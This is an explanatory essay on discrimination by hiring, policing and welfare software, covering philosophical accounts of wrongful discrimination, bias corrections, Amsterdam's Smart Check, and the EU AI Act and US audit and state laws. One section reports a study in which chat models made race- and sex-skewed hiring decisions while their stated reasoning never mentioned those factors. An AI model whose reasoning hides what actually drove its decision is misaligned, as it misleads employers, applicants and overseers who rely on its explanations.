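Suppose a million women apply for jobs through one platform, and its software recommends them one percentage point less often than equally suited men. That gap changes 10,000 decisions. If one recommended applicant in twenty gets the job, about 500 women miss out on work, and nobody can say which ones. A single false match changes only one decision, but it may put someone in jail for 17 months. The scoring gap affects far more people, but the jailing is a far graver harm and far harder to reverse.

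One response is to add up the losses. If each of the 500 women spends two extra months out of work, together they lose 1,000 months of employment. That total outweighs Gatlin's 17 months in jail unless a month in jail is at least 59 times as bad as a month without a job. But men get the 500 jobs, so total employment may not fall, and the wrong is in who bears the loss. When police jail an innocent man, nobody gains except perhaps the person who committed the crime. Many philosophers also reject adding small losses across people to outweigh one person's grave loss. They would compare Gatlin with the worst-affected woman and judge his loss to be greater.

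The total also leaves out how the decisions are distributed among individuals. The same 10,000 lost recommendations could be spread across 10,000 women, one each, or fall on 400 women who each apply for 25 jobs and are recommended for none. An audit that reports only the gap in percentage points doesn't distinguish these cases, although the harm in the second is much closer to egregious.

Hiring software is worth auditing even when the gaps it produces between groups are small, because it affects many people and nobody but an auditor will notice the gaps. The severity of a wrongful arrest is a good reason to require more evidence before each arrest. Adopting these policies does not require deciding whether 10,000 lost recommendations are worse than one wrongful jailing.

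### Lost opportunities and demeaning portrayals

Every outcome in the table deprives someone of an opportunity, money or liberty, which researchers often call allocative harm. Software can also portray a group as inferior or out of place without making a decision about anybody, which they often call representational harm. For example, when Roy and colleagues asked chat models to invent orthopaedic surgeons, fewer than 1 in 400 had women's names, though no surgeon lost a job as a result.

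The severity tests are hard to apply to such a portrayal. Each reader loses almost nothing, but there may be millions of readers, and there is no decision to appeal. The harm may come later, if a girl who keeps seeing male surgeons doesn't consider becoming one, or a recruiter comes to expect surgeons to be men. Those effects are difficult to trace to one program, because films, schoolbooks and hospitals present the same picture.

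Decisions can also demean people. Rite Aid employees stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl after a false alert. The incident was plainly worse than the small loss of time or money it caused.

### What makes discrimination wrong

Philosophers disagree about whether demeaning treatment is wrong in itself or only because of its effects. To test these views, they look for cases of discrimination that do no harm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Discrimination* describes a manager who fires a woman because he dislikes women. She soon finds a better-paid job and never learns his motive, and the firing does not affect the position of women in general. Many people still feel that he wronged her.

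Amazon's recruiting tool may be a real example, if the company is right that its recruiters never used it to evaluate candidates. Robert Williams's mistaken arrest in Detroit did obvious harm. The two cases show how three accounts differ.

Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen argues that discrimination is wrong because of the harm it does, and he gives extra weight to harm to people who are already badly off. On this view, if Amazon is right that nobody relied on its tool, the tool wronged nobody, although using it would have been wrong. The arrest of Williams was wrong because of what it did to him and his family, and it was worse if it added to the disadvantages that Black Americans already face.

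Critics object that one person's contribution to a group's disadvantage is usually too small to matter. This objection is weaker for software, because one vendor's product can screen applicants for more than a hundred employers. Slavny and Parr (2016) also argue, in *Harmless Discrimination*, that discrimination can be wrong even when it harms nobody. A defender of the harm account can answer that a sexist manager whose discrimination harms nobody has a bad character but did nothing impermissible, or that he broke a rule worth keeping because discrimination usually does harm. The second answer suits Amazon's tool better, because a model has no character, but a rule against building models that penalise women would prevent harm at other companies.

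Deborah Hellman argues that discrimination is wrong when it demeans people, which happens when someone with power over them treats them as having lower worth. Whether an act demeans depends on how others can reasonably interpret it given the group's history, not on what the person intended or how the victim feels. Amazon had power over its applicants, and a lower rating for the word "women's" is easy to interpret as contempt. But the ratings were internal, so it is unclear what they expressed to anyone before Reuters reported them. The police had power over Williams when they arrested him, and they have a long history of treating Black men as suspects. Robert Dillon, who is white, was also falsely accused after a face match. Hellman's account explains why race might make Williams's arrest worse than Dillon's, but not why it is bad to arrest either man by mistake. It doesn't need to explain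 that, because someone can accept her account and still count harm as a separate wrong.

One objection to this account concerns a tourist who unknowingly uses a local slur. If nobody is hurt and the tourist couldn't have known better, the word's conventional meaning hardly seems enough to make the act wrong. Hellman explains indirect discrimination differently, as compounding an earlier injustice. An employer does this by selecting for schooling in a place where past discrimination kept a minority out of school. This explanation fits the warehouse company better than "demeaning" does, because its model carried the managers' unfair ratings into new decisions.

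Sophia Moreau argues in *The Relevance of Deliberative Freedom* that discrimination can also take away people's freedom to decide how to live without having to treat a trait such as race or sex, or other people's assumptions about it, as a drawback, and without having the trait constantly in mind. Employers may assume that a Black applicant who arrives late for an interview is lazy, but that a white one got stuck in traffic. A woman who hears about tools like Amazon's may wonder whether to delete her chess club from her résumé, even if no such tool ever scores her. After Williams's arrest, other Black residents of Detroit had reason to worry that a poor camera image might lead to their own arrest.

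Moreau argues that discrimination by secret systems still takes away people's freedom to decide, because that freedom requires real options. Someone who considers moving to a neighbourhood where every landlord would refuse him because of his ethnicity only thinks he has a choice. This argument responds to an apparent problem for the account, which is that a woman who never sees an advertisement, and never learns that it existed, isn't made to think about her sex at all.

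Nobody has a right to be free of every such burden. Moreau compares two hockey players, one who faces fierce competition in Canada because the sport is popular there, and one whom a league bans because she is a woman. The first player's burden comes from what everyone in the society happens to value, while the second's comes from other people's assumptions about women and denies her a choice that equally able men have. A hiring model that accurately measures the skills a job needs is like the competition, but one that lowers women's scores because past managers preferred men is more like the ban.

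Sangiovanni argues in *Discrimination, Pluralism, and Social Subordination* that the loss of this kind of freedom isn't a separate reason to object to discrimination. A trait is likely to weigh on someone's every decision only if many people treat those who have it badly, so the loss of freedom may just result from the group's low standing. Moreau already counts low standing as a separate wrong, along with denying people goods they need to take part in society as equals. Even if Sangiovanni is right, Moreau's account draws attention to people whom a count of biased decisions misses, such as women who don't apply.

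Proxies are a problem for all of these accounts. If an input matched sex for every applicant, using it would have the same effect as using sex, even if no one at the company had thought about women. Hugo Cossette-Lefebvre and Lippert-Rasmussen call this "non-direct" discrimination because it fits neither of the usual categories. In *Wrongful Discrimination*, Lippert-Rasmussen (2025) concludes that harm, disrespect and social inequality each explain algorithmic discrimination less well than they explain ordinary prejudice, and calls the prospects for a single account "bleak".

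The accounts differ less for an employer or a police force than this suggests. On all of them, it is wrong to penalise women because past managers did, if applicants lose jobs as a result. Moreau argues that imposing even an unintended disadvantage without justification is negligent, because the operator has failed to give equal weight to the interests of the people affected. An operator that never compares its error rates by group may well be negligent in this sense.

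### Whether accurate profiling is wrong

The examples so far have involved mistakes. It is harder to decide whether police may use race when it does help to predict crime. Risse and Zeckhauser, in *Racial Profiling* (2004), argue that police sometimes may. They assume that members of some racial groups are more likely to commit certain crimes, and that stopping or searching them more often prevents more crime than anything else the police could do with the same money and disruption. If either assumption is false, they see no case for profiling.

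In one of their examples, 10% of a group engages in an illegal activity, compared with 5% of the whole population. Searching only that group would find twice as many offenders per search as searching people at random. They don't recommend this, because everyone else would then know they could offend safely, and potential terrorists would recruit from groups the police ignored. The best policy would be to search people from every group, but at different rates.

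The main harm of profiling is resentment, hurt and lost trust in the police. Risse and Zeckhauser call most of this harm "expressive", meaning that other practices cause it and profiling brings it to the surface. They think profiling would offend almost nobody in a United States without racism, and that banning it in the country as it is would leave Black Americans only slightly better off. A utilitarian should therefore count only the harm that profiling adds, which may be less than the benefit of reducing crime.

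Their defence is narrow. It excludes police abuse and any use of race beyond what helps to reduce crime. It also requires that police profile white people too where that would be useful, and that the public know the reasoning. They doubt that the argument would justify drug searches on the New Jersey Turnpike, and they admit they can't prove the added harm is small.

Annabelle Lever disputed that estimate in *Why Racial Profiling is Hard to Justify*. Risse defended the original argument in a reply also called *Racial Profiling*, and Lever then disputed the estimate again. Lever (2007) argues that profiling worsens racism as well as reflecting it. It encourages people to picture criminals as Black, and probably discourages Black people from working or living in white areas and from joining the police. She cites an estimate that police arrest only 2% of Black people in a given year, so a racial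 profile casts suspicion mostly on innocent people.

Lever also argues that existing racism doesn't make the added harm easier to justify. She borrows the philosopher Sally Haslanger's example of a hospital that is short of sterile gloves. Doctors should save the gloves for patients with weak immune systems, because a minor infection could kill them. Similarly, a stop that would merely annoy someone else may be a serious burden for a person who already suffers from racism. She concludes that profiling can't be a normal part of police work, though it might be acceptable in exceptional circumstances. Hosein (2018) goes further and argues that profiling Black Americans or Muslims is impermissible even when it reduces crime, while profiling white men may be permissible, because the groups have different histories.

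Lever's argument about harm is stronger. Even if Risse and Zeckhauser are right that banning profiling would leave most racism in place, the part it would remove still matters. Their strongest point is that the interests of crime victims, many of whom are Black, also count, but this supports profiling only if profiling works. Yet in their own footnotes they cite a newspaper report that Massachusetts police were more likely to search the cars of Black and Hispanic drivers, while white drivers were more likely to face drug charges after a search.

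Software makes it easier to check whether race improves predictions. Risse and Zeckhauser note that their argument fails if other information already provides most of race's predictive value. An agency can test this by training one model with race and one without it. The same test works for nationality. Suppose a fraud model finds 300 violations per 1,000 investigations without nationality and 305 with it. The agency would be treating every foreign national as more suspect to find five more violations. Even a large improvement might only reflect past investigators looking harder at foreigners, unless the test used a random sample of cases.

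Risse and Zeckhauser don't think their argument about police searches applies directly to hiring. Police may have seconds to decide whom to search, and their aim is public safety. An employer has time to collect better information about each applicant and has no comparable public purpose. Their argument therefore wouldn't justify using a model that predicted from sex how long a supervisor would stay, however accurate it was.

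### How the EU's AI Act grades uses

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates software according to its use. It bans a few uses, imposes detailed duties on "high-risk" ones, requires disclosure for some others, such as chatbots, and leaves most software alone. A company can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover for a banned use, and up to €15 million or 3% for breaking the high-risk duties, whichever is higher in each case.

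Since February 2025, the act has banned software that predicts, based solely on profiling or personality traits, whether a person will commit a crime. Police may still use software to support a human assessment that already rests on objective, verifiable facts linked to a crime. The ban is aimed at systems like the list of likely offenders in Pasco County, Florida, but the word "solely" is open to dispute, as it was in the UN committee's description of racial profiling. The ban covers predictions about people, so software that only scores places, as PredPol's did, falls outside it.

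The EU's AI Act classifies hiring software as high-risk, along with systems that decide who receives public benefits and many police systems, including face recognition on recorded images. Developers of these systems must manage risks, check their data for bias and design the systems so that people can oversee them. The act also gives people a right to an explanation of some high-risk decisions that seriously affect them, which would help them discover discrimination and contest it.

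The act sorts uses into tiers in advance, so the tiers don't reflect how severe the resulting harm turns out to be. Software that targets job advertisements is in the same tier as a police face search, although the first may keep someone from seeing a vacancy and the second may put someone in jail. Sorting in advance lets developers know their duties before anyone is harmed, but it also means that the number of people affected and the operator's knowledge have little influence on the tier.

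Most of the EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems don't apply yet. Companies and agencies were due to meet them from 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) changed the timetable. The amendments entered into force on 27 July, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for the uses listed in the act's Annex III. DLA Piper lists employment, access to essential services and law enforcement among those uses. The amendments also extend the legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias, which makes it harder for an operator to claim that it had no lawful way to check.

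The same amendments also ban AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their explicit consent and systems that generate child sexual abuse material, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* by AKOS, the Slovenian regulator. AKOS says both bans start on 2 December 2026, a year before the duties for hiring software.

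## What corrections and laws have achieved

Most of the EU AI Act's duties for hiring software don't apply yet, so nobody can judge their effect. Developers have been trying to correct biased models since long before the Act, and New York City has required audits of some hiring tools since 2023.

### Three places to correct a model

A developer can change the data, the training goal, or how the company uses the scores. At the warehouse company described earlier, managers recorded 180 of 1,000 men and 120 of 1,000 women as successes, although each group had 200 able workers.

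Changing the data often means reweighting it, so that some records count for more than others in training. In a method that Faisal Kamiran and Toon Calders described in 2012, the weight for a record with group g and label y is

weight = (share of people in g × share of people with y) / share of people with both

The weight compares how common a kind of record would be if sex and success were unrelated with how common it is in the file:

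| Record | Number in the file | Number if unrelated | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man, success | 180 | 150 | 0.83 |
| Man, no success | 820 | 850 | 1.04 |
| Woman, success | 120 | 150 | 1.25 |
| Woman, no success | 880 | 850 | 0.97 |

The vendor then trains the model as before, but with the weights. Without the weights, when the only input was a proxy that matched sex for 90% of people, the model scored people at 17.4% or 12.6% depending on the proxy's value, whereas it now scores everyone at 15%.

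This makes the model less accurate at predicting the managers' labels, but those labels were wrong, and the company loses nothing. If it hires 1,000 of the 2,000 people, the old model finds 174 recorded successes, while the new one can only choose at random and finds about 150. Either way, the company hires about 200 able people. If the labels had instead recorded who stayed for two years, and the company needed people to stay, the new model would have found about 24 fewer of them.

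Reweighting also fails in some cases. Suppose the vendor adds the flawless test of ability. Able people score 87% or 63% without weights, depending on the proxy, and 85% or 68% with them. Weighting narrows the gap, but a company that fills 200 places from the top of the list still takes 180 men and 20 women.

To change the goal of training, the developer adds a penalty for disparity, and the program looks for the model with the lowest total:

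total = error rate + λ × gap in selection rates

Suppose one model is wrong 15.0% of the time and has a gap of 20 percentage points, while another is wrong 15.6% of the time and has a gap of 8 points. If λ is above 0.05, the second model has the lower total of error rate plus λ times the gap. Someone has to choose λ, which sets how much accuracy to give up for a smaller gap. A model that meets a fairness constraint in training may still violate it later, as Bommasani and colleagues found with some of pymetrics' models.

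The third option is to leave the model unchanged and set a separate threshold for each group. With 200 places and the flawless test, the company could take the 100 highest-scoring men and the 100 highest-scoring women. All 200 would be able, so this correction would not lower the quality of those selected, and it would work where reweighting failed. Raising a single threshold for everyone can also shrink a gap, but British police chiefs reversed such an increase because forces were losing leads.

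### Whether group thresholds discriminate

Critics object that separate thresholds are themselves disparate treatment. A man and a woman with the same score can get different decisions solely because of their sex. In the US, Title VII has prohibited employers since 1991 from using different cutoff scores on employment-related tests on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin.

Defenders of separate thresholds reply that the same score may not mean the same thing for both groups. At the warehouse company, women tend to score lower than equally able men because managers underrated women. A single threshold therefore treats equally able people differently, and a separate threshold for women corrects the error.

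The defenders' argument is good where someone can show that the scores are biased, but not where the scores are accurate and the groups really differ. The ban in Title VII also makes no exception for biased tests, so critics have the stronger legal case in US hiring.

Reweighting is easier to defend, because the finished model gives two people with identical records the same score. In the New Haven firefighters' case, the Supreme Court said that before giving a test, employers may consider how to design it to be fair to people of every race. Once the results were in, the city could discard them because of race only if it had strong evidence that it would otherwise be liable for disparate impact. Training a model looks more like designing a test than discarding its results, but it is unsettled how far courts will accept the comparison.

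### The search for a less discriminatory alternative

An employer may be able to reduce a disparity without losing accuracy. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, half of each group are suited to the job, and two models both reject everyone who is unsuited. The first recommends 45 of the suited men and 25 of the suited women, while the second recommends 36 and 34. Each model misses 30 suited people, so it is right 85% of the time, but the impact ratio is 0.56 for the first and 0.94 for the second.

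Such differences can come from the choice of inputs, the label or the random numbers used to start training. A developer can therefore train many models, drop those that are not accurate enough and compare the disparities of the rest. For example, the new label in the corrected health score nearly doubled the share of Black patients, and the score predicted emergencies almost as well as before.

A developer who picks the model with the smallest measured gap should measure that gap again on fresh data, because the first measurement may be low by luck. If 100 models all have a true gap of 10 points, and each measurement has an independent error with a standard deviation of 3 points, the smallest measured gap will be about 2.5 points.

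Searching for less discriminatory alternatives matters in court because the last step of a disparate-impact claim depends on them. Before machine learning, finding one could mean designing a new exam. Now a vendor can produce hundreds of candidate models in an afternoon. An applicant can't do this without the vendor's data, and the plaintiffs suing Workday failed to get even the company's bias tests.

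### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tried reweighting on a model called Smart Check, which chose welfare applications for investigation. The city wanted to investigate fewer people, find more real problems among them and avoid bias against vulnerable groups. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes how the city gave journalists its code and ran their tests on its own confidential records.

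The model had 15 inputs, none of them explicitly sex or ethnic background, and flagged applications that scored above 0.56. It learned from past investigations. The first version produced these results:

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
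| Wrong flags, out of all flags | 39.6% | 33.3% |

As with COMPAS, the direction of the bias depends on the measure. By the last one, the model was biased against Dutch applicants. The city decided to equalize the second measure, so that needless investigations would be spread evenly across the groups.

The drawback of that choice was that false positive rates could still differ between the groups. By these figures, about 60% of non-Dutch applications and 47% of Dutch ones deserved a closer look. If the model had wrongly flagged 15% of all applications in each group, the city would have met its goal, but the false positive rate, the share flagged among applications that didn't deserve a closer look, would have been about 37% for non-Dutch applicants and 28% for Dutch ones.

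The city reweighted past applications by nationality. Among those that deserved investigation, it gave more weight to applications from people with Western nationalities and less to those from people with non-Western ones. It did the reverse for applications that did not deserve investigation. Before the change, the model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with non-Western nationalities as people with Western ones. Afterwards, it wrongly flagged the two groups at nearly equal rates.

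Other gaps grew, including the one between full-time parents and people without children. A more accurate model could have narrowed several gaps at once, so Lighthouse Reports overstates the case when it calls trade-offs between fairness measures mathematically guaranteed.

From June to August 2023 the city used the corrected model on every incoming application, and the bias changed direction. The model was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. The city had found bias in the same two directions in caseworkers' earlier decisions. The number of investigations rose, but the chance that one would find a problem hardly changed. In late November 2023 the city announced that it would shelve the model.

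The extra investigations probably resulted from a threshold that was too low, since more than half of the training cases deserved investigation, whereas caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of welfare recipients. Raising the threshold would have been easy. The change in direction is harder to explain. The city had chosen its weights to fit past cases, and the people who applied that summer may have differed from those in the earlier cases. The pilot also lasted only three months, so chance may have played a part.

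The city had followed the recommended practices and spent heavily on them, according to the investigation as republished by the Pulitzer Center. It had also committed in the Dutch Algorithm Register to deciding after the pilot whether the new method was better for residents. The correction failed, but the city measured the failure and stopped within months, whereas Rotterdam had used its model for about four years.

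### Instructions and internal edits for language models

An employer that uses a commercial chat model can't reweight the model's training data. The easiest alternative is to instruct the model not to discriminate. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) tested four such instructions, ranging from a short legal reminder to a detailed statement of fair hiring principles.

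In simple tests, the instructions kept racial gaps in interview rates close to zero. Karvonen and Marks then added details a real employer might include, such as the company's name, location and a description of its culture from its careers page. Adding Meta's details widened Mistral Small 24B's gap from 2 percentage points to 11, in favour of Black candidates. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points. Asking the models to reason first removed the gap, but telling them to accept only the top 10% of candidates brought it back. Whenever a gap appeared, it favoured Black candidates and women, even after the researchers deleted the language about diversity from Meta's description.

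Reading the models' reasoning didn't expose the bias. Claude 4 Sonnet's decisions on 63 résumés changed when the name suggested a different race or sex, but neither was ever mentioned in its reasoning.

Karvonen and Marks also tried editing the model's internal signals, the lists of numbers it calculates as it reads. They averaged these lists over texts about each group and took the difference between the averages as a direction, u. For any new list v, they measured its position along that direction (v · u) and moved it to b, the midpoint between the two groups:

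v′ = v − (v · u − b)u

Suppose the average position along the direction is 4 for texts about white people and −2 for texts about Black people. The edit moves a résumé to the midpoint, 1, whether it started at 3 or −2. Everything at right angles to the direction stays the same. The researchers made this edit at every layer of the model and for every word or part of a word, for both race and sex.

The gaps fell below 2.5 points in every test, and usually below 1. The edit also worked when the only clue to race was membership in a historically Black college's alumni network, even though the researchers had derived the direction from other texts. On a general knowledge test, three of the four edited models lost between 0.1 and 1.1 points, and the smallest model, Gemma-3 12B, lost 3.7.

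Editing a model's internal signals was far more reliable than giving it instructions, but it requires access to those signals. An employer that sends résumés to a company's model over the internet would have to rely on that company to do the editing. The tests covered only Black and white candidates and men and women, and mostly left out detailed job descriptions. Editing out sex also may not remove a penalty for something else that disadvantages women, such as a career gap.

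*Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo, April 2026) reached a similar conclusion about instructions. The study gave several models 120 résumés under different names or pronouns. Neither asking the models for reasons nor adding a statement about diversity, equity and inclusion reliably reduced gender bias. Asking for reasons also made the models up to 40% less likely to hire any candidate.

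Before any correction, the models were more likely to hire women but often recommended paying them less, so an audit of hiring decisions alone would have missed the bias in pay. The study tested old models such as Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, so it is weak evidence about current ones. It also measures bias as one minus a p-value, a score that rises with the number of résumés even if the gap stays the same.

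### New York City's audit law

New York City's Local Law 144 took effect in July 2023. It requires employers to have an independent auditor test certain hiring and promotion tools every year for disparities by race and sex, publish a summary and notify candidates. It sets no minimum impact ratio, so the law allows an employer to publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students checked the websites of 391 employers about five months after the law took effect. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. The 95% of employers without an audit report did not necessarily break the law. Some may not use such tools, and the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other factor or lets it overrule other conclusions. Employers decide for themselves whether their tools meet these conditions. The study therefore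 calls it "null compliance" when outsiders can't tell whether an employer has broken the law or is exempt.

Employers also have a financial reason to stay silent. A fine of $1,500 a day comes to at most $547,500 a year, while a published disparity could help someone bring a discrimination case that would cost the employer much more.

In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected all 116 audits they could find up to November 2024. In 53% of them, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8, always in a comparison that involved race. In the earlier study, 96% of individual ratios were above 0.8. The two figures are compatible because that study's 13 distinct reports contained 386 ratios, so 4% would average about one low ratio per report.

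The published ratios may not mean much. Some auditors made up test data, in one case with a random number generator. Others pooled several employers' applicants, so readers couldn't tell how the tool had worked at any one company. In 83% of audits, the race or sex of some applicants was missing.

Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much the missing data could change impact ratios. For example, if a tool selects 50 of 100 applicants known to be Black, and the highest rate for any group is 60%, the impact ratio is 0.83. If another 40 applicants did not give their race, and all 40 were Black, the ratio would be 0.60 if the tool rejected them all and 1.07 if it selected them all. In the worst case, where all the missing applicants belonged to the group and were rejected, 70% of the ratios they could check might have been below 0.8. If the missing applicants had the same racial mix as the others,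 the figure was 28%.

In December 2025 the state comptroller, who audits public agencies, called enforcement of New York City's AI hiring law ineffective, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city had found one problem in 32 companies' published audits, and the comptroller's staff found at least 17 in the same audits. The staff also made test calls about hiring tools to the city's hotline, and 75% never reached the responsible department.

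The department agreed to most of the recommendations. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) predicts tougher enforcement under a new commissioner with more staff and money, and advises companies to list their hiring tools. New York City Council's *A Local Law to conduct a study and publish a report* (2026) orders research on how such tools affect employees. So far the law has produced some public information about hiring tools, but no evidence that it has reduced discrimination.

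### The federal retreat and the fear of quotas

Executive Order 14281, signed in April 2025, directed federal agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement a lower priority (Mills, 2026, *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*). In 2026, the Justice Department issued an opinion against the disparate-impact theory, and the EEOC planned to withdraw the four-fifths guidelines. None of this changes Title VII, so applicants can still sue. But a rejected applicant rarely has the evidence or money to do so, whereas an agency can demand records and represent thousands of people at once.

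Supporters of the retreat argue that disparate-impact liability pushes employers toward quotas. For example, an employer whose model recommends 60 of 100 men and 42 of 100 women has an impact ratio of 0.70. The employer could pay for a study to show that the model predicts good work, but might still lose in court. It could instead quietly recommend six more women, which would raise the ratio to 0.80 at almost no cost. Recommending them because of their sex would be unlawful but hard to detect.

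Opponents of the retreat from disparate-impact liability answer that the law never required equal results. Employers can defend a job-related method, and Title VII states that it doesn't require preferential treatment to correct an imbalance. Without disparate-impact liability, a company would have little legal reason to examine a model that disadvantages women by accident.

The records from hiring tools are evidence against a strong version of the quota argument, in which fear of liability led most employers to equalize their results. If that were true, ratios below 0.8 would not appear in half of the New York audits, and the pymetrics records would show hardly any adverse impact. But some employers may still have adjusted their results, and neither set of records shows what employers would have done without the threat of a lawsuit. Comparing their selection rates before and after April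 2025 would be a better test, although private lawsuits and state laws have kept employers under some pressure.

### State laws at the end of 2026

Four states have gone in different directions:

| State | Status in December 2026 | Main effect on hiring tools |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois | In force since 1 January 2026 | Bans discriminatory use and requires notice |
| Connecticut | First duties since 1 October 2026, notices from 1 October 2027 | An employer can't use the tool as a defence |
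| California | Civil-rights rules since October 2025, privacy rules from 1 January 2027 | Applies discrimination law to automated decisions and adds privacy duties |
| Colorado | Due to start on 1 January 2027, with a lawsuit over enforcement | Requires notice, explanation and human review |

Illinois comes closest to replacing what federal agencies have given up. Its amended Human Rights Act prohibits using AI in employment decisions where it has a discriminatory effect, whatever the employer intended. The act also includes a duty to notify people, according to Cunningham and Witt (2026). Mills explains that Connecticut's law stops employers from arguing that the software was responsible. The state's human rights commission may take an employer's bias testing into account, which gives employers a reason to test but doesn't guarantee them protection.

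California regulators are paying more attention to AI hiring tools, according to PYMNTS's *California Tightens Scrutiny of AI Hiring Tools Amid Reports of Racial Bias* (2026). Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* (2026) says the state's new privacy rules will not apply to many systems, because they bind only businesses covered by the underlying privacy law.

Colorado has retreated the furthest. In 2024 it passed the first broad state law on AI, which included a duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination and a requirement for impact assessments, but the law never took effect. On 14 May 2026 the governor signed a replacement that drops both provisions, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) and DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) explain. An employer using a biased model could therefore comply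 with the new act by sending every required notice, although it might still violate the state's ordinary discrimination law.

Only the attorney general can enforce the new act. The AI company xAI had sued over the old act, and the court order pausing enforcement also covers the new one. Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, reported that the pause was still in place in October. Crenshaw (2026), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, reports that the attorney general's office has said it will focus on "egregious and intentional violations", but complains that this promise is vague and not binding. For applicants, the word "intentional" is the bigger problem, because few developers intend their models to discriminate.

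The most promising part of Colorado's law is human review. After a rejection in which software played a material part, the employer has 30 days to explain the decision, and the applicant can ask for a person to reconsider it where that is commercially reasonable. The reviewer must have the training and authority to overrule the software, and must look at the relevant evidence rather than simply defer to the result. Those conditions address the main weakness of human review in experiments, where people often followed biased advice. But the applicant has to request the review, and someone who doesn't suspect the software has little reason to ask for one.
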